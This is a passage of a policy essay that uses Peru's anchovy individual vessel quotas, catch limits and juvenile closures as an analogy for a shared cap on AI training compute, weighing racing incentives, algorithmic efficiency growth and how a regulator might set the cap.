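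### What the quotas added to profits

Kroetz and colleagues also estimated the steel fleet's profits by applying one large company's fishing costs, from two years before the reform and two years after it, to the whole fleet and comparing them with revenue. In 2013 dollars, first-season profit rose from $29 a tonne in 2008 to $157 in 2011, and second-season profit rose from $17 to $145.

To separate the effect of the quotas from that of the world market, they estimated what 2011 would have looked like without the reform. They kept the 2008 mix of fishmeal grades and valued it at 2011 Chilean export prices, because they had no Peruvian prices by grade. They assumed that boats would have received the same fraction of the export price as in 2008, that the catch would have been the same, and that real costs would have stayed at $94 a tonne.

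| Steel fleet, profit per tonne | First season | Second season |
|---|---|---|
| 2008, observed | $29 | $17 |
| 2011, estimated without quotas | $66 | $49 |
| 2011, observed | $157 | $145 |

World prices therefore account for 25% to 30% of the increase. The rest was $91 a tonne in one season and $96 in the other, or $265 million and $191 million across the 2011 catch. Profit was 65% and 63% of revenue in the two seasons, and would have been 41% and 34% without quotas. The study's abstract mistakenly gives 34–41% as the level before the reform, but the observed figures for 2008 were 23% and 15%.

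These sums probably overstate what Peru gained. The steel fleet mostly belongs to companies that own the plants, so most of its fish never goes on sale. Kroetz and colleagues valued it at the market price, which comes mainly from sales by wooden boats. When that price rises, a company that processes its own catch looks more profitable at sea and less profitable on land, and the two cancel out. Landings in 2011 were also much larger than in most other years under quotas. And the estimate assumes that the reform had no effect on world prices, although Peru made between 23% and 38% of the world's fishmeal in those years.

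Fishing itself didn't get much cheaper. Costs fell from $94 a tonne to $84 in 2011, then rose to $121 in 2013. Higher crew pay explains a good deal of that rise. On the company's boats of 300 to 440 cubic metres, crew costs went from about $32 a tonne in 2008 to $59 in 2013, before adjusting for inflation. The theory of the race predicts big savings when the race ends. These figures don't show such savings, but they cover fuel, crew, fees and upkeep, and leave out the money owners had invested in their boats, which accounted for all of the waste in the two-boat example.

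Kroetz and colleagues do not claim that the quotas caused the rise in profit. They point out that the labour market or the amount of fish could have changed over the same years, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule that out.

Natividad used a control group to test whether the quotas raised productivity, measured as the quantity of fish that a ship or firm landed. The south got its quotas a few months after the northern-central region, so he compared the same ships and firms across the two regions. He also compared ships that had received larger and smaller quotas. He found no gain in productivity. One possible reason is that the surplus boats had helped find fish, so the remaining boats had less information about where to look.

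Kroetz and colleagues object that the south is a poor control because many boats fish in both regions, and that the method assumes steel and wooden boats reacted the same way. Their tables support the first point by showing that fishing in the south changed even before it had quotas. In the first season of 2009, the number of steel boats fishing there fell from 333 to 207 and their catch dropped by two-thirds.

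The finding on productivity also matters less than it first appears, because the catch limit fixes how much the whole fleet can land, and the average firm can't land more unless other firms leave. The reform was meant to take the same fish with fewer boats and less hurry. Natividad himself thinks some of the benefit was real rather than just a transfer from plants to boats, because firms also committed fewer infractions, made better products and fell behind on fewer bank loans.

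Boats stopped all going out at the same time in the season that quotas began, and it is hard to think of another cause. The evidence that the fleet shrank is nearly as strong. How much richer this made Peru is much less certain.

### A race for compute and a race for the lead

AI developers already race to have the most capable model. No government yet caps their total training compute, but a shared cap could add a second race, like the one in Peru's anchovy fishery, to use up the limit before rivals do.

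Suppose two developers share a cap of 10²⁷ operations a year, and each has enough chips to perform 10²⁵ a day. They use up the cap in 50 days and get 5 × 10²⁶ operations each. If one of them doubles its chips, it gets two-thirds of the total, just as the bigger boat got two-thirds of the fish. Both would have a reason to buy more chips than they need, and to start training in January whether or not they were ready. A developer that spent February testing its last model or improving its security would leave more of the cap for its rival.

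Surplus chips would be less wasteful than surplus boats. A data centre that has to stop training can often switch to inference and earn money from customers, whereas a boat that has reached the limit may sit idle until the next season. Haste would be more worrying than in Peru, where its worst results were rotten fish and dirty bays, because a developer in a hurry might train a dangerous model without adequate precautions.

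Individual shares should end this race. A developer guaranteed 5 × 10²⁶ operations keeps its full allowance even if a rival starts first. Peruvian boats changed their behaviour within a single season. But developers have to trust the guarantee. If a government might cut the cap in July after an accident, they would want to finish training by June. Fixing the cap for short periods and delaying any cut until the next one would reduce that risk, but it would also stop the government from reacting quickly.

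Bargaining power would probably also shift. Developers now compete for scarce chips, so the companies that sell or rent them are in a strong position. Under a tight cap, permits would be scarce and chips less so. Developers that already held permits could bargain for lower chip prices, as the boat owners bargained for higher fish prices. Chip makers and cloud companies would therefore have good reason to oppose the scheme.

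None of this would end the race for the most capable model. Suppose the same two developers, with equal and guaranteed shares of compute, each have a new model and must decide whether to spend three months testing it before release. If both test or both skip the tests, they split the market and earn $10 billion each. If only one skips the tests, it releases first and earns $14 billion, while the other earns $6 billion. As with upgrading the boat, each developer earns more by skipping the tests, whatever the other does, and its share of compute doesn't change that.

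The quotas worked in Peru because they fixed what the owners were competing for, tonnes of fish. Compute is only one input to what developers compete for, and better algorithms can make up for having less of it.

Peru's fishmeal improved once companies couldn't gain by landing more anchovy, because they put their effort into getting more value from each tonne. Developers with a fixed amount of compute would have the same incentive to get more capability from each operation, which would weaken a cap meant to slow AI down.

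Shares might still ease some of the pressure in the race for the lead. Part of that pressure comes from a developer's fear that a rival is secretly training a model ten times larger. If every developer's share were public and inspectors could check how much each one used, nobody could get far ahead simply by spending more. Developers would still fear that a rival had better algorithms.

A government would have to reduce what a developer gains by being ahead to weaken the race itself. A limit on the capability of new models would do that if developers couldn't profit by reaching the limit first. Plan A goes further by making companies share their algorithms, on the theory that no company will rush to make a discovery that all its rivals can use. Governments could adopt either measure without dividing compute into shares.

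## Overfishing and the total catch limit

A government that manages a fishery decides how much the fleet may catch in total and who may catch it. Peru's reform changed the rules on who may catch anchovy. The country has limited the total anchovy catch since 1966, according to *Actores que intervienen en las recomendaciones de la cuota de pesca*, by four scientists at the state institute IMARPE (Castillo, Bouchon and colleagues, 2024).

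People often merge the decision to limit the total catch with the decision to divide it into vessel quotas. The Environmental Defense Fund's summary, *Peruvian Anchoveta Northern-Central Stock Individual Vessel Quota Program*, lists a yearly reserve of 5 million tonnes of anchovy among the features of the quota system. The ministry could keep the same reserve without vessel quotas and let boats compete for the rest. Natividad cites research arguing that individual quotas can prevent fisheries from collapsing, but when quotas and a firm catch limit are introduced together, it is hard to tell which helped. The OECD's *Policies for the future of fisheries and aquaculture in Peru* treats the two separately, crediting the vessel quotas with making the anchovy fishery more efficient and the monitoring system with guiding catch limits and closures.

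In the south, the first catch limit came with the quotas, in 2009. Kroetz and colleagues report that the government had been reluctant to restrict fishing there because Chile shares the stock and its fleet would gain if Peru caught less. In the second season of 2010, the limit was 450,000 tonnes and the fleet landed fewer than 3,000. Because the catch was so far below the limit, dividing the limit among the boats didn't protect any fish.

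### How Peru sets the limit

IMARPE's research ships survey the anchovy with sonar twice a year, in February to April and again in September and October. The strength of the echo indicates where the schools are and how dense they are. In August and September, when most spawning takes place, scientists also count eggs in the water and work back to the weight of the adults that laid them:

spawning biomass = (eggs laid per day ÷ eggs per adult per day) × average weight of an adult

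In a hypothetical example, half the adults are female, a tenth of the females spawn on any day and each spawning female lays 10,000 eggs, so the average is 500 eggs per adult per day. A survey estimate of 125 trillion eggs a day then implies 250 billion adults, which weigh 5 million tonnes at 20 grams each.

IMARPE feeds the survey results into a population model and projects the stock forward under four forecasts of sea conditions. If the sea was behaving abnormally during the survey, it uses the previous survey instead and updates it with the model and with samples from commercial catches. The ministry, PRODUCE, receives a decision table. For the first season of 2022, when the estimated northern-central biomass was 9.8 million tonnes, it gave these catches in millions of tonnes:

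| Sea conditions | Harvest rate about 30% | About 32% | About 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable | 1.91 | 2.02 | 2.20 |
| Neutral | 2.15 | 2.28 | 2.48 |
| Neutral to favourable | 2.34 | 2.48 | 2.71 |
| Favourable | 2.60 | 2.76 | 3.01 |

The same stock could therefore support a limit of 1.9 million tonnes or 3 million, depending on the forecast and on how much risk the ministry accepts. IMARPE recommends a rate of at most 35% and aims to leave about 5 million tonnes of spawning fish in the sea. It calculates the rate inside its model, so the limit is usually less than 35% of the surveyed biomass. Between 2019 and 2022, the highest catches it listed for neutral conditions were 24% to 34% of that biomass.

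PRODUCE sets the final limit and can add a "social quota" to protect jobs and incomes. Castillo and colleagues report that in the eight seasons from 2019 to 2022, the ministry set the limit above the scientists' recommendation five times and below it three times. This count doesn't distinguish small excesses from large ones, but it shows that the ministry didn't treat the recommendation as a ceiling.

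PRODUCE can also end a season before the fleet reaches the total catch limit if boats are catching too many young fish, if spawning begins or if the sea becomes unusually warm.

### Harvest rates before and after 2009

The harvest rate is a season's landings divided by the estimated biomass. The rates below use the northern-central landings and biomass figures from Kroetz and colleagues and combine the steel and wooden fleets.

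| Year | Biomass, first season (million tonnes) | Harvest rate, first season | Biomass, second season (million tonnes) | Harvest rate, second season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 7.6 | 25% | 6.0 | 34% |
| 2007 | 7.7 | 39% | 7.7 | 28% |
| 2008 | 9.8 | 32% | 4.5 | 47% |
| 2009 | 7.2 | 47% | 7.2 | 27% |
| 2010 | 6.2 | 40% | 4.8 | 16% |
| 2011 | 9.2 | 40% | 6.8 | 37% |
| 2012 | 8.9 | 29% | 5.2 | 14% |
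| 2013 | 11.9 | 17% | 10.0 | 22% |

The first-season rate rose from 32% to 47% in 2009, when it should have dropped if the quotas had made fishing more cautious. It was still 40% in 2011. It averaged 32% in the three years before the reform and 35% in the five years after it. By the standard IMARPE applied a decade later, the fleet took too much in the first seasons of 2009, 2010 and 2011.

Second seasons look better, with the average falling from 36% before the reform to 23% after it. Much of that fall comes from 2010, when the ministry closed the season early, and from 2012, when it set a very low limit. The 2009 figure is also unreliable. IMARPE did only one sonar survey that year, so Kroetz and colleagues used the same biomass for both seasons, although the fleet had already landed 3.4 million tonnes in the first.

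The clearest change came a few years after individual quotas began, when the ministry, PRODUCE, reduced the share of the stock that boats could catch. Before the second season of 2010, the estimated biomass was 4.8 million tonnes and PRODUCE set a limit of 2.07 million, or 43% of the stock. Two years later, the estimate was 5.2 million tonnes and the limit was 810,000, or about 16%. (Kroetz and colleagues also give a limit of 410,000 tonnes for that season, but boats landed 743,000 tonnes and their individual allowances add up to 786,000.) Boats had individual quotas in both seasons.

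The same figures suggest that PRODUCE did not always adhere to the 5-million-tonne reserve, at least in the early years. In the second seasons of 2008 and 2010, it opened the fishery even though the estimated stock was already below 5 million tonnes.

Eight years of data, only three of them from before the reform, can't show how the quotas affected the stock. Anchovy numbers swing widely for reasons unrelated to fishing, and in 2008 the biomass estimate fell by more than half between the first season and the second. The harvest rate can also jump when fishing changes little. Landings in the first season of 2009 were only 9% higher than a year earlier, and most of the rise in the harvest rate came from a 26% drop in the biomass estimate.

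Those estimates are uncertain too. Castillo and colleagues put the observation error at 0.10 for the summer surveys and 0.15 for later surveys in the year. If the 2009 estimate was off by up to 10% in either direction, the true rate that season was between 43% and 52%. Nobody knows, also, what limits the ministry would have set if the boats had still been racing.

The quotas seem to have helped the ministry enforce whatever limit it chose. In 2008, before the quotas began, the fleet landed 4% more than the limit in the first season and 7% more in the second. Under quotas, it stayed below the limit in all ten northern-central seasons from 2009 to 2013, assuming the reported landings are accurate. Before the quotas, the ministry had to guess when a fleet landing around 100,000 tonnes a day would reach the total, and closing the season one day late could put the catch 3% to 5% over. With individual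 quotas, each boat stops when it reaches its own tonnage. The ministry also holds back up to 2.2% of the limit as a cushion.

Part of the apparent overshoot in 2008 may come from how Kroetz and colleagues sorted the data, since they counted fish landed between seasons as part of the previous season.

### Young fish

A limit in tonnes doesn't distinguish between young fish and adults. Peru treats anchovy shorter than 12 centimetres as juveniles, many of which have not yet spawned. Weight rises roughly with the cube of length, so a tonne of 10-centimetre fish contains about 2.7 times as many fish as a tonne of 14-centimetre ones but uses the same amount of quota.

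Discards make the harm harder to measure. If a crew throws small fish back dead, those fish aren't counted in the landings, and the harvest rates above are underestimates. One aim of the quota programme was to cut discards by at least 10%. Ending the race to fish gave crews more time to be selective, but a fixed tonnage can give an owner a reason to dump small fish and save his quota for more valuable ones. This incentive is probably weak in Peru, where the price of the catch doesn't depend on how many juveniles it contains.

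The ministry has sometimes closed the whole fishery to protect young fish, as it did in the second season of 2010. The closure protected the stock much better than the limit did, but the fleet had to forgo more than half of the season's permitted catch.

Since 2014 the ministry has also closed small areas for a few days at a time. In principle this is much cheaper, because schools tend to consist mostly of juveniles or mostly of adults, and boats can fish elsewhere. In the first season of 2015, officials closed 150 areas and said that this had prevented the capture of 206,000 tonnes of juveniles (Towers 2015, *Temporary Fishing Closures Saved 206,000 tonnes of Juvenile Anchovy*).

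Englander (2022), in *Information and Spillovers from Targeting Policy in Peru's Anchoveta Fishery*, estimated that the closures instead increased the total catch of juveniles by 48%.

He studied the 410 closures that the ministry declared in the northern-central region between 2017 and 2019. Each lasted three to five days and covered 1,328 square kilometres on average. By then, crews had to report the location, weight and percentage of juveniles every time they hauled in a net. An official watched the reports appear on a digital map and drew a rectangle around any cluster that seemed to have too many juveniles. The rules allowed a closure when juveniles made up more than 10% of the fish, but officials used their discretion and closed far fewer areas than they would have if they had applied that threshold strictly.

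Closed areas have more juveniles to begin with, so comparing them directly with open areas would mislead. Englander instead made use of chance differences between samples. Crews measure only about 200 fish from a net that may hold several million, so one area can appear to have more juveniles than another even when both have the same mix of young and old fish. He wrote an algorithm that grouped nearby catches into 973 areas that the ministry could have closed. He then compared the areas it did close with similar ones it left open, using detailed records of fish lengths that the companies kept and officials never saw. Crews had under-reported juveniles, so he corrected their figures with measurements that independent inspectors took in port.

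The closures reduced the juvenile catch inside the closed areas while they were shut. But boats caught more juveniles just outside the boundaries and after the areas reopened, and they took an extra 1.2 billion from the areas about to shut in the hours between the announcement and the start of each closure. The 48% increase is the sum of all the effects within 50 kilometres and up to four days after reopening.

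Englander's explanation is that every captain can learn from a closure where the fish are. Anchovy are hard to find. On an average day in the season, the chance that any boat catches some in a given square of about 11 by 11 kilometres is 0.5%, but it rises to 31% if a boat caught some there the day before. The ministry closes only areas where boats have been catching fish, so each announcement shows other captains where those catches were made.

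If he is right, the tip should matter most to captains who didn't already have the information. Juvenile catch rose by 87% among boats that hadn't fished in the area the day before and didn't change among boats that had, which makes his explanation fairly convincing. The areas the ministry closed had somewhat denser catches beforehand than the ones it left open, which could exaggerate the effect, but the two groups of areas were similar on his other measures of how good the fishing was.

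The ministry has claimed that 174 closures in 2017 and early 2018 protected more than a million tonnes of juveniles, without explaining how it reached that figure. An estimate that counted only the young fish inside the closed areas would leave out those that boats caught nearby.

Englander found that boats filled more of the total catch limit with juvenile fish, while the limit still constrained the fleet's tonnage. He suggests that a tax on juveniles could reduce the juvenile catch to the best level, but the industry opposes one.

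### The 2026 season

This year has tested the system more than any since the reform. PRODUCE opened the first northern-central season in April with a limit of 1,914,049 tonnes. That was 36% below last year's 3 million tonnes, which had been the highest limit since 2018, according to WeAreAquaculture's *Peru's anchovy quota has been announced* (2026).

Because the shares are fixed, every boat's allowance fell by the same 36%. Produce's *Listado de asignación de límites máximos de captura por embarcación* (2025) gives each boat's share and tonnage for the first season of 2025. Applying the same shares to the 2026 limit gives the following:

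| Boat | Quota share | 2025 vessel quota (tonnes) | At the 2026 limit (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bryan* (steel) | 0.23065% | 6,920 | 4,415 |
| *C&Z 3* (steel) | 0.11591% | 3,477 | 2,219 |
| *Buenaventura* (wooden) | 0.05153% | 1,546 | 986 |

An equal percentage cut is harder on small owners. A company with 40 boats can leave some in port and fill the rest, while the owner of a single wooden boat still has to maintain it.

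A coastal El Niño and a government suspension restricted fishing far more than the lower limit did. The El Niño warmed the sea, drove the anchovy deeper and raised the proportion of juveniles, according to Semana Económica's *Resultados para Pesca*. On 11 June, Vega Lavado (2026) reported in *Gobierno suspende pesca de anchoveta por riesgo a la biomasa* that the government had suspended industrial fishing in the region. Nationwide anchovy landings that month were 629 tonnes, down from 462,302 in June 2025, according to official statistics reported in Crónica Viva's *Sector pesca en el Perú retrocedió 51,94 % en junio* (2026).

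The season did not recover. In mid-August, a quick IMARPE survey found that juveniles made up 65% of the fish by number and 48% by weight. The fish were also low in fat, and fewer were spawning than normal for the time of year. On 20 August, Peláez (2026) reported in *PRODUCE concluye la primera temporada de pesca de anchoveta* that the ministry was ending the season.

In October PRODUCE decided not to open a second season. Sonar surveys showed that the biomass had fallen by 28% since the southern summer and that 79% of the fish were juveniles, according to Gestión's *Produce descarta segunda temporada de pesca de anchoveta* (2026). The industry association warned that the fleet would be idle until 2027. The separate southern fishery had a second season, from July to December, with a limit of 251,000 tonnes.

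Percentages spread a cut evenly only when the ministry makes it before fishing starts. Owners who waited to fish lose the most from a mid-season closure, as Copes warned. Suppose two boats each had an allowance of 4,415 tonnes in 2026, and by 11 June one had landed all of it and the other only 1,000 tonnes. The closure deprived the second boat of its remaining 3,415 tonnes, which it couldn't carry over to another season.

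Castillo and colleagues say that heavy fishing without adequate controls worsened the stock's decline in the El Niño years of 1972–73, 1982–83 and 1997–98. In 2026 the ministry stopped the fleet within weeks, but it is too early to know whether this was enough. It is also unclear how much of the 28% fall came from El Niño and how much from the previous year's large catch limit, and some of the missing fish may have moved rather than died.

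### Setting a safe total for compute

The argument from Peru requires that the total catch stayed within safe limits, and for the most part it seems to have done so. The stock survived, and the biomass estimate for early 2013 was the highest of the period. Of the 30 Peruvian fish stocks that scientists assess, the OECD counts 97% as above the limits for biological sustainability. But the fleet was taking 40% or more of the northern-central anchovy in the first three years of quotas, which left little margin for a bad year. The main checks on the catch were the surveys, the lower limits after 2011 and the ministry's willingness to close the fishery. The quota shares made it easier to hold boats to the total.

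A government that copied only the shares would therefore miss the total limit, which matters more for safety. It would still need a way to choose a total for training compute and a body to advise on it. That body could adapt IMARPE's decision table by replacing sea conditions with possible rates of algorithmic progress, with a lower compute cap for faster progress. But it would have no equivalent of the sonar survey, because nobody can measure how much training compute is safe.

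The government would also be under pressure to set the limit higher than advised. PRODUCE did so in five of eight seasons, despite Peru's more than half a century of experience with catch limits and a collapse that the industry still remembers. AI developers are richer than fishing companies, and a compute regulator would have no past collapse to point to.

Percentage shares would make it easy to tighten a compute cap. If a cap of 10²⁷ operations fell by 36%, a developer with a 20% share would go from 2 × 10²⁶ operations to 1.28 × 10²⁶. The loss might be harder to absorb than in a fishery. A boat with 36% less quota stops fishing sooner and still sells 64% of the fish. A developer that had planned to spend its whole allowance on one run would have sized its model to match, and a cut halfway through could leave it with a poorly trained model and too little compute to start again.

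A cap on operations would also apply regardless of what developers use them for, just as a tonnage limit applies regardless of the age of the fish. A regulator might respond with something like an area closure, suspending one kind of training after a model turned out to be dangerously good at something. Englander's study suggests this could backfire. Every other developer would learn from the announcement which methods produce powerful models, and those outside the ban, or quick enough to act before it began, could use them. A confidential order to one developer would reveal less, but its rivals couldn't know that the rules applied to everyone.

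## Stock renewal: what a limit protects in fish and in compute

How much a lower anchovy catch this year adds to later catches depends on how fast the stock grows. The simplest model of a fish stock is a single line:

next year's biomass = this year's biomass + growth − catch

Growth is the weight the stock gains as young fish join it and older fish get bigger, minus the weight it loses to predators, disease and old age. If the catch equals growth, the stock stays the same size and the fleet can take the same amount every year.

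A small stock grows slowly because it has few parents, and a very large one because it runs short of food. Fréon and colleagues use the standard formula for this, the logistic equation:

growth = *r* × biomass × (1 − biomass/*K*)

Here *r* is the rate at which a small stock would multiply with plenty of food, and *K* is the largest stock the sea can feed. With invented values of 0.8 for *r* and 20 million tonnes for *K*, the stock grows as follows:

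| Biomass (million tonnes) | Growth in a year (million tonnes) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 4.0 |
| 15 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 0 |

The largest sustainable catch is 4 million tonnes a year, from a stock of 10 million. The same catch would destroy a stock of 5 million. It would fall to 4 million tonnes after one year, 2.6 million after two and 0.3 million after three, and in the fourth year the fleet couldn't find enough fish to fill its limit.

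For real anchovy, *K* changes with ocean conditions. Fréon and colleagues cite fish scales in seabed sediment as evidence that the stock has risen and fallen in irregular cycles of 20 to more than 100 years, and in some versions of their model *K* rises and falls in a wave. If *K* fell to 10 million tonnes in the example, a stock of 5 million would grow by only 2 million a year, so a catch of 3 million, sustainable until then, would start to shrink it.

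### What quota holders gain by waiting

Suppose a stock of 5 million tonnes grows by 3 million a year, the fleet has been catching all of that growth, and the ministry cuts the limit to 2 million for one year. The stock rises to 6 million tonnes. A stock of that size grows by 3.36 million a year, so the fleet can catch that much every year from then on.

The owner of a boat with a 0.2% share normally lands 6,000 tonnes. He lands 4,000 in the year of the cut and 6,720 in every later year, so he makes up the lost catch in less than three years. Under the old shared limit he couldn't have counted on this, because faster boats might have taken the extra fish.

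A quota holder's share gives him a reason to support a lower total catch, but no reason to fish less on his own. If he alone leaves 2,000 tonnes in the sea, the fleet's sustainable catch rises by about 800 tonnes a year. His 0.2% share of that is 1.6 tonnes, so the ministry still has to impose the limit.

The case for catching less now so the stock can grow is also weaker for anchovy than for a steadier fish. If the carrying capacity, *K*, falls to 10 million tonnes just after the fleet cuts its catch, a stock of 6 million tonnes grows slightly less than a stock of 5 million would. The fleet can still catch the million tonnes it left behind, unless an El Niño kills them or drives them away first. Peru's ministry has often set limits above the scientific advice, so it isn't safe to assume that quota shares have made the industry reliably support cautious limits.

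### Idle chips and lasting models

The stock of AI chips has an equation too:

next year's chips = this year's chips + new chips − retired chips

The number of new chips depends on factories, electricity and money, not on how many operations companies left unused the year before. If a developer leaves 100,000 chips idle for a 30-day month, it loses 72 million chip-hours and gains no extra chip-hours in later months.

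Saving a chip for later is a poor investment, even though an idle chip might last a little longer than a busy one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the growth in operations per dollar of hardware at about 1.3-fold a year. A chip left idle for two years would compete with new ones offering about 1.7 times as many operations per dollar.

The models that developers train do accumulate. Customers use up a season's fishmeal, but a trained model is a file that its owner can keep, copy and run for as long as suitable hardware exists. After five years under a constant compute cap, five years' worth of models would remain. Old models may become less dangerous as people build defences against them, for example by fixing the software flaws those models can find. But lowering the cap next year would not affect a model that somebody has already trained or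 stolen.

A developer can also build on an old model. Training has two main stages. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict text, and in *reinforcement learning*, it attempts tasks and the developer rewards good results. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives a larger gap for two OpenAI models, GPT-4o at 127 and o3 at 149. So a developer with a small allowance could get much more out of pretraining it did years earlier.

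Compute is closer to carbon than to fish in this respect. Carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere, and a yearly limit on emissions only slows the build-up. Most of the people who benefit from the limit also don't hold permits.

If a government cuts a compute cap by a third, a developer with a 20% share loses a third of its permitted operations, and there is no stock whose recovery would later restore them. The developer may still gain something, since it could sell its scarcer permits for more and has some interest in avoiding a disaster that would turn the public against AI. But an anchovy boat owner can expect his own catch to grow as the stock recovers, while most of the benefit of safer AI goes to people who hold no permits. A compute regulator should therefore expect nearly all permit holders to lobby for a higher cap.

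A compute cap most plausibly preserves time. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that developers agree on limits and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone. Time is less dependable than a fish stock, because anchovy breed without help, while a delay is useful only if researchers and governments act during it. A cap without a milestone could expire with the world no better prepared.

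### Better algorithms and a shrinking cap

A constant cap allows more effective compute (operations adjusted for algorithmic efficiency) each year as developers find better methods and data. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses this concept but acknowledges that it neglects many important features of algorithmic progress.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that efficiency grows about sixfold a year. They began by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using 1,324 test scores. In their formula, a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

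score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Epoch AI, the research group behind the work, then combines the capability scores with data on training compute to estimate how much of the improvement came from more compute and how much from better software.

If the effective compute from each operation grows sixfold a year, a constant cap of 10²⁷ operations would be equivalent to 6 × 10²⁷ of today's operations after one year and 3.6 × 10²⁸ after two. To hold effective compute constant, the regulator would have to divide the cap by six every year, a cut of about 83%. After three years the cap would be 4.6 × 10²⁴ operations, and a developer with a 20% share would have about 9 × 10²³.

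Other estimates are much lower. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses a rate of about threefold a year, from an earlier study led by Ho. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found a 12-fold gain in efficiency from better data and a 3.7-fold gain from better models. Multiplying these gives a gain of about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

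| Growth in efficiency per year | Effective compute after two years of a constant cap | Yearly cut that holds it constant |
|---|---|---|
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 36-fold | 83% |
| 3-fold (earlier estimate) | 9-fold | 67% |
| 1.9-fold (Patel and Han) | 3.5-fold | 47% |

Patel and Han's rate is probably too low for the largest models. They used at most 10¹⁹ operations per run and studied only pretraining, so they missed any gains from reinforcement learning and from methods that help only at a larger scale. Even so, their rate implies a yearly cut to the compute limit that is larger than the 36% cut to Peru's first-season anchovy limit in 2026.

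The cap may also need to start lower than older estimates of training compute suggest. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's pretraining results in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a response to Pachocki. Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's 2023 order required companies to report only models above that figure. An annual cap of 10²⁷ operations, shared equally among ten developers, would let each train a model of this size every year.

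In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) says the figure includes reinforcement learning and calls it bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov replies that the word "most" allows for Anthropic's strongest models having used more. That is a fair point, but if a regulator based its cap on the few largest runs, the others would still have plenty of room.

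The figure covers the compute that went into finished models, but developers also use a great deal on experiments. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law review article, notes that estimates of training compute usually include only the final pretraining run. The European Union's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would count nearly everything that could make models more capable, even if that included some harmless work. A regulator has to decide which compute counts before it sets a cap, because a cap on final runs alone would let developers use unlimited compute to find better algorithms.

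### Compute as a limit on research

Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a cap that covered experiments might slow algorithmic progress. If it did, the yearly cuts could be smaller.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of software progress ∝ labour⁰·⁵⁵ × research compute⁰·⁴⁵

Labour includes the work of AI agents as well as people. An example from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) illustrates what a cap might do. A company lowers the share of its compute that goes to capabilities research from 66% to 20%. With the same labour, software progress would, by the formula, run at about 58% of its former speed. If efficiency had been growing sixfold a year, it would now grow about 2.9-fold, and the regulator could hold effective compute constant with a yearly cut of 65% instead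 of 83%.

The company could regain its old speed with about 2.7 times as much research labour. AI agents might supply that labour, but they also run on chips. Dean and Larsen count the compute that agents use for capabilities work as part of the restricted compute, so the company couldn't simply replace experiments with more agents.

The extent to which a shortage of compute slows AI research is disputed. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that extra labour has about doubled the speed of AI research without compute holding it back, and argues that this rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks. Davidson still thinks compute could become a bottleneck later. Tadepalli objects that a company whose researchers become more productive has reason to buy more compute for them, so productivity and compute probably grew together. The testing group METR attributed 80% of Anthropic's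 recent acceleration to AI, and Tadepalli's correction brings that below 50%. If Tadepalli is right, the recent speed-up is weak evidence of how research would progress under a cap that stopped compute from growing.

Some methods also work well only in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a method that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a run of 10²⁰ operations and 4-fold in a run of 10²⁵. A cap that kept runs small would deprive developers of most of that gain and stop them from discovering methods whose benefits appear only in larger runs. Davidson expects scale dependence to have a small effect on the overall pace of progress, but was considering whether AI could improve itself rapidly without more chips, not how a cap would affect progress.

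A broad cap would probably slow algorithmic progress without stopping it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn that continued progress would create an *overhang*, a build-up of better methods that developers have found but may not fully use. If a regulator tightened the cap for two years to offset sixfold annual progress, then restored the original cap, effective compute would jump 36-fold at once. Somebody could also steal the unused methods and apply them outside the cap.

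A fishery that rests for two years has more fish at the end, whereas an AI industry that keeps doing research under a compute cap can build dangerous models more quickly once the cap is lifted. Larsen and colleagues still think such limits are worth having, because the delay helps unless the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time did good. They would prefer to limit algorithmic progress as well. At the least, a government that plans to lift a cap should raise it in small steps.

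### What could replace the biomass survey

Before each season IMARPE estimates how much anchovy is in the sea. A compute regulator would need to estimate how much capability a given number of operations can now produce, and then apply a simple rule:

next cap = target effective compute ÷ efficiency index

The target is a political choice about risk, and no survey can supply it. The index is something that people can try to measure.

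The most direct way to measure efficiency growth would be a standard test. Each year an official laboratory would use the latest methods to train models to a fixed level of capability and record how many operations this took. If it took a sixth as many as the year before, efficiency would have grown sixfold. Patel and Han's experiment is a small public version of this. Small runs need little compute, but they can miss the methods that matter most in large ones. In Davidson's example, a test at 10²⁰ operations would find a 10% gain when the gain at 10²⁵ was 300%. Public methods also lag behind what the leading developers use in private, so the laboratory would need access to those developers' code and data.

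Benchmark scores are easier to collect, but Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size, as a thermometer does. A ten-point gain on a capability index may therefore mean a lot or a little, whereas a tonne of anchovy is the same amount in any season. The Ho team's single scale also hides differences between developers. Claude models scored higher than predicted on a coding benchmark, and several scored lower than predicted on one that uses images. A regulator worried about cyberattacks might therefore set the wrong cap if it relied on an average.

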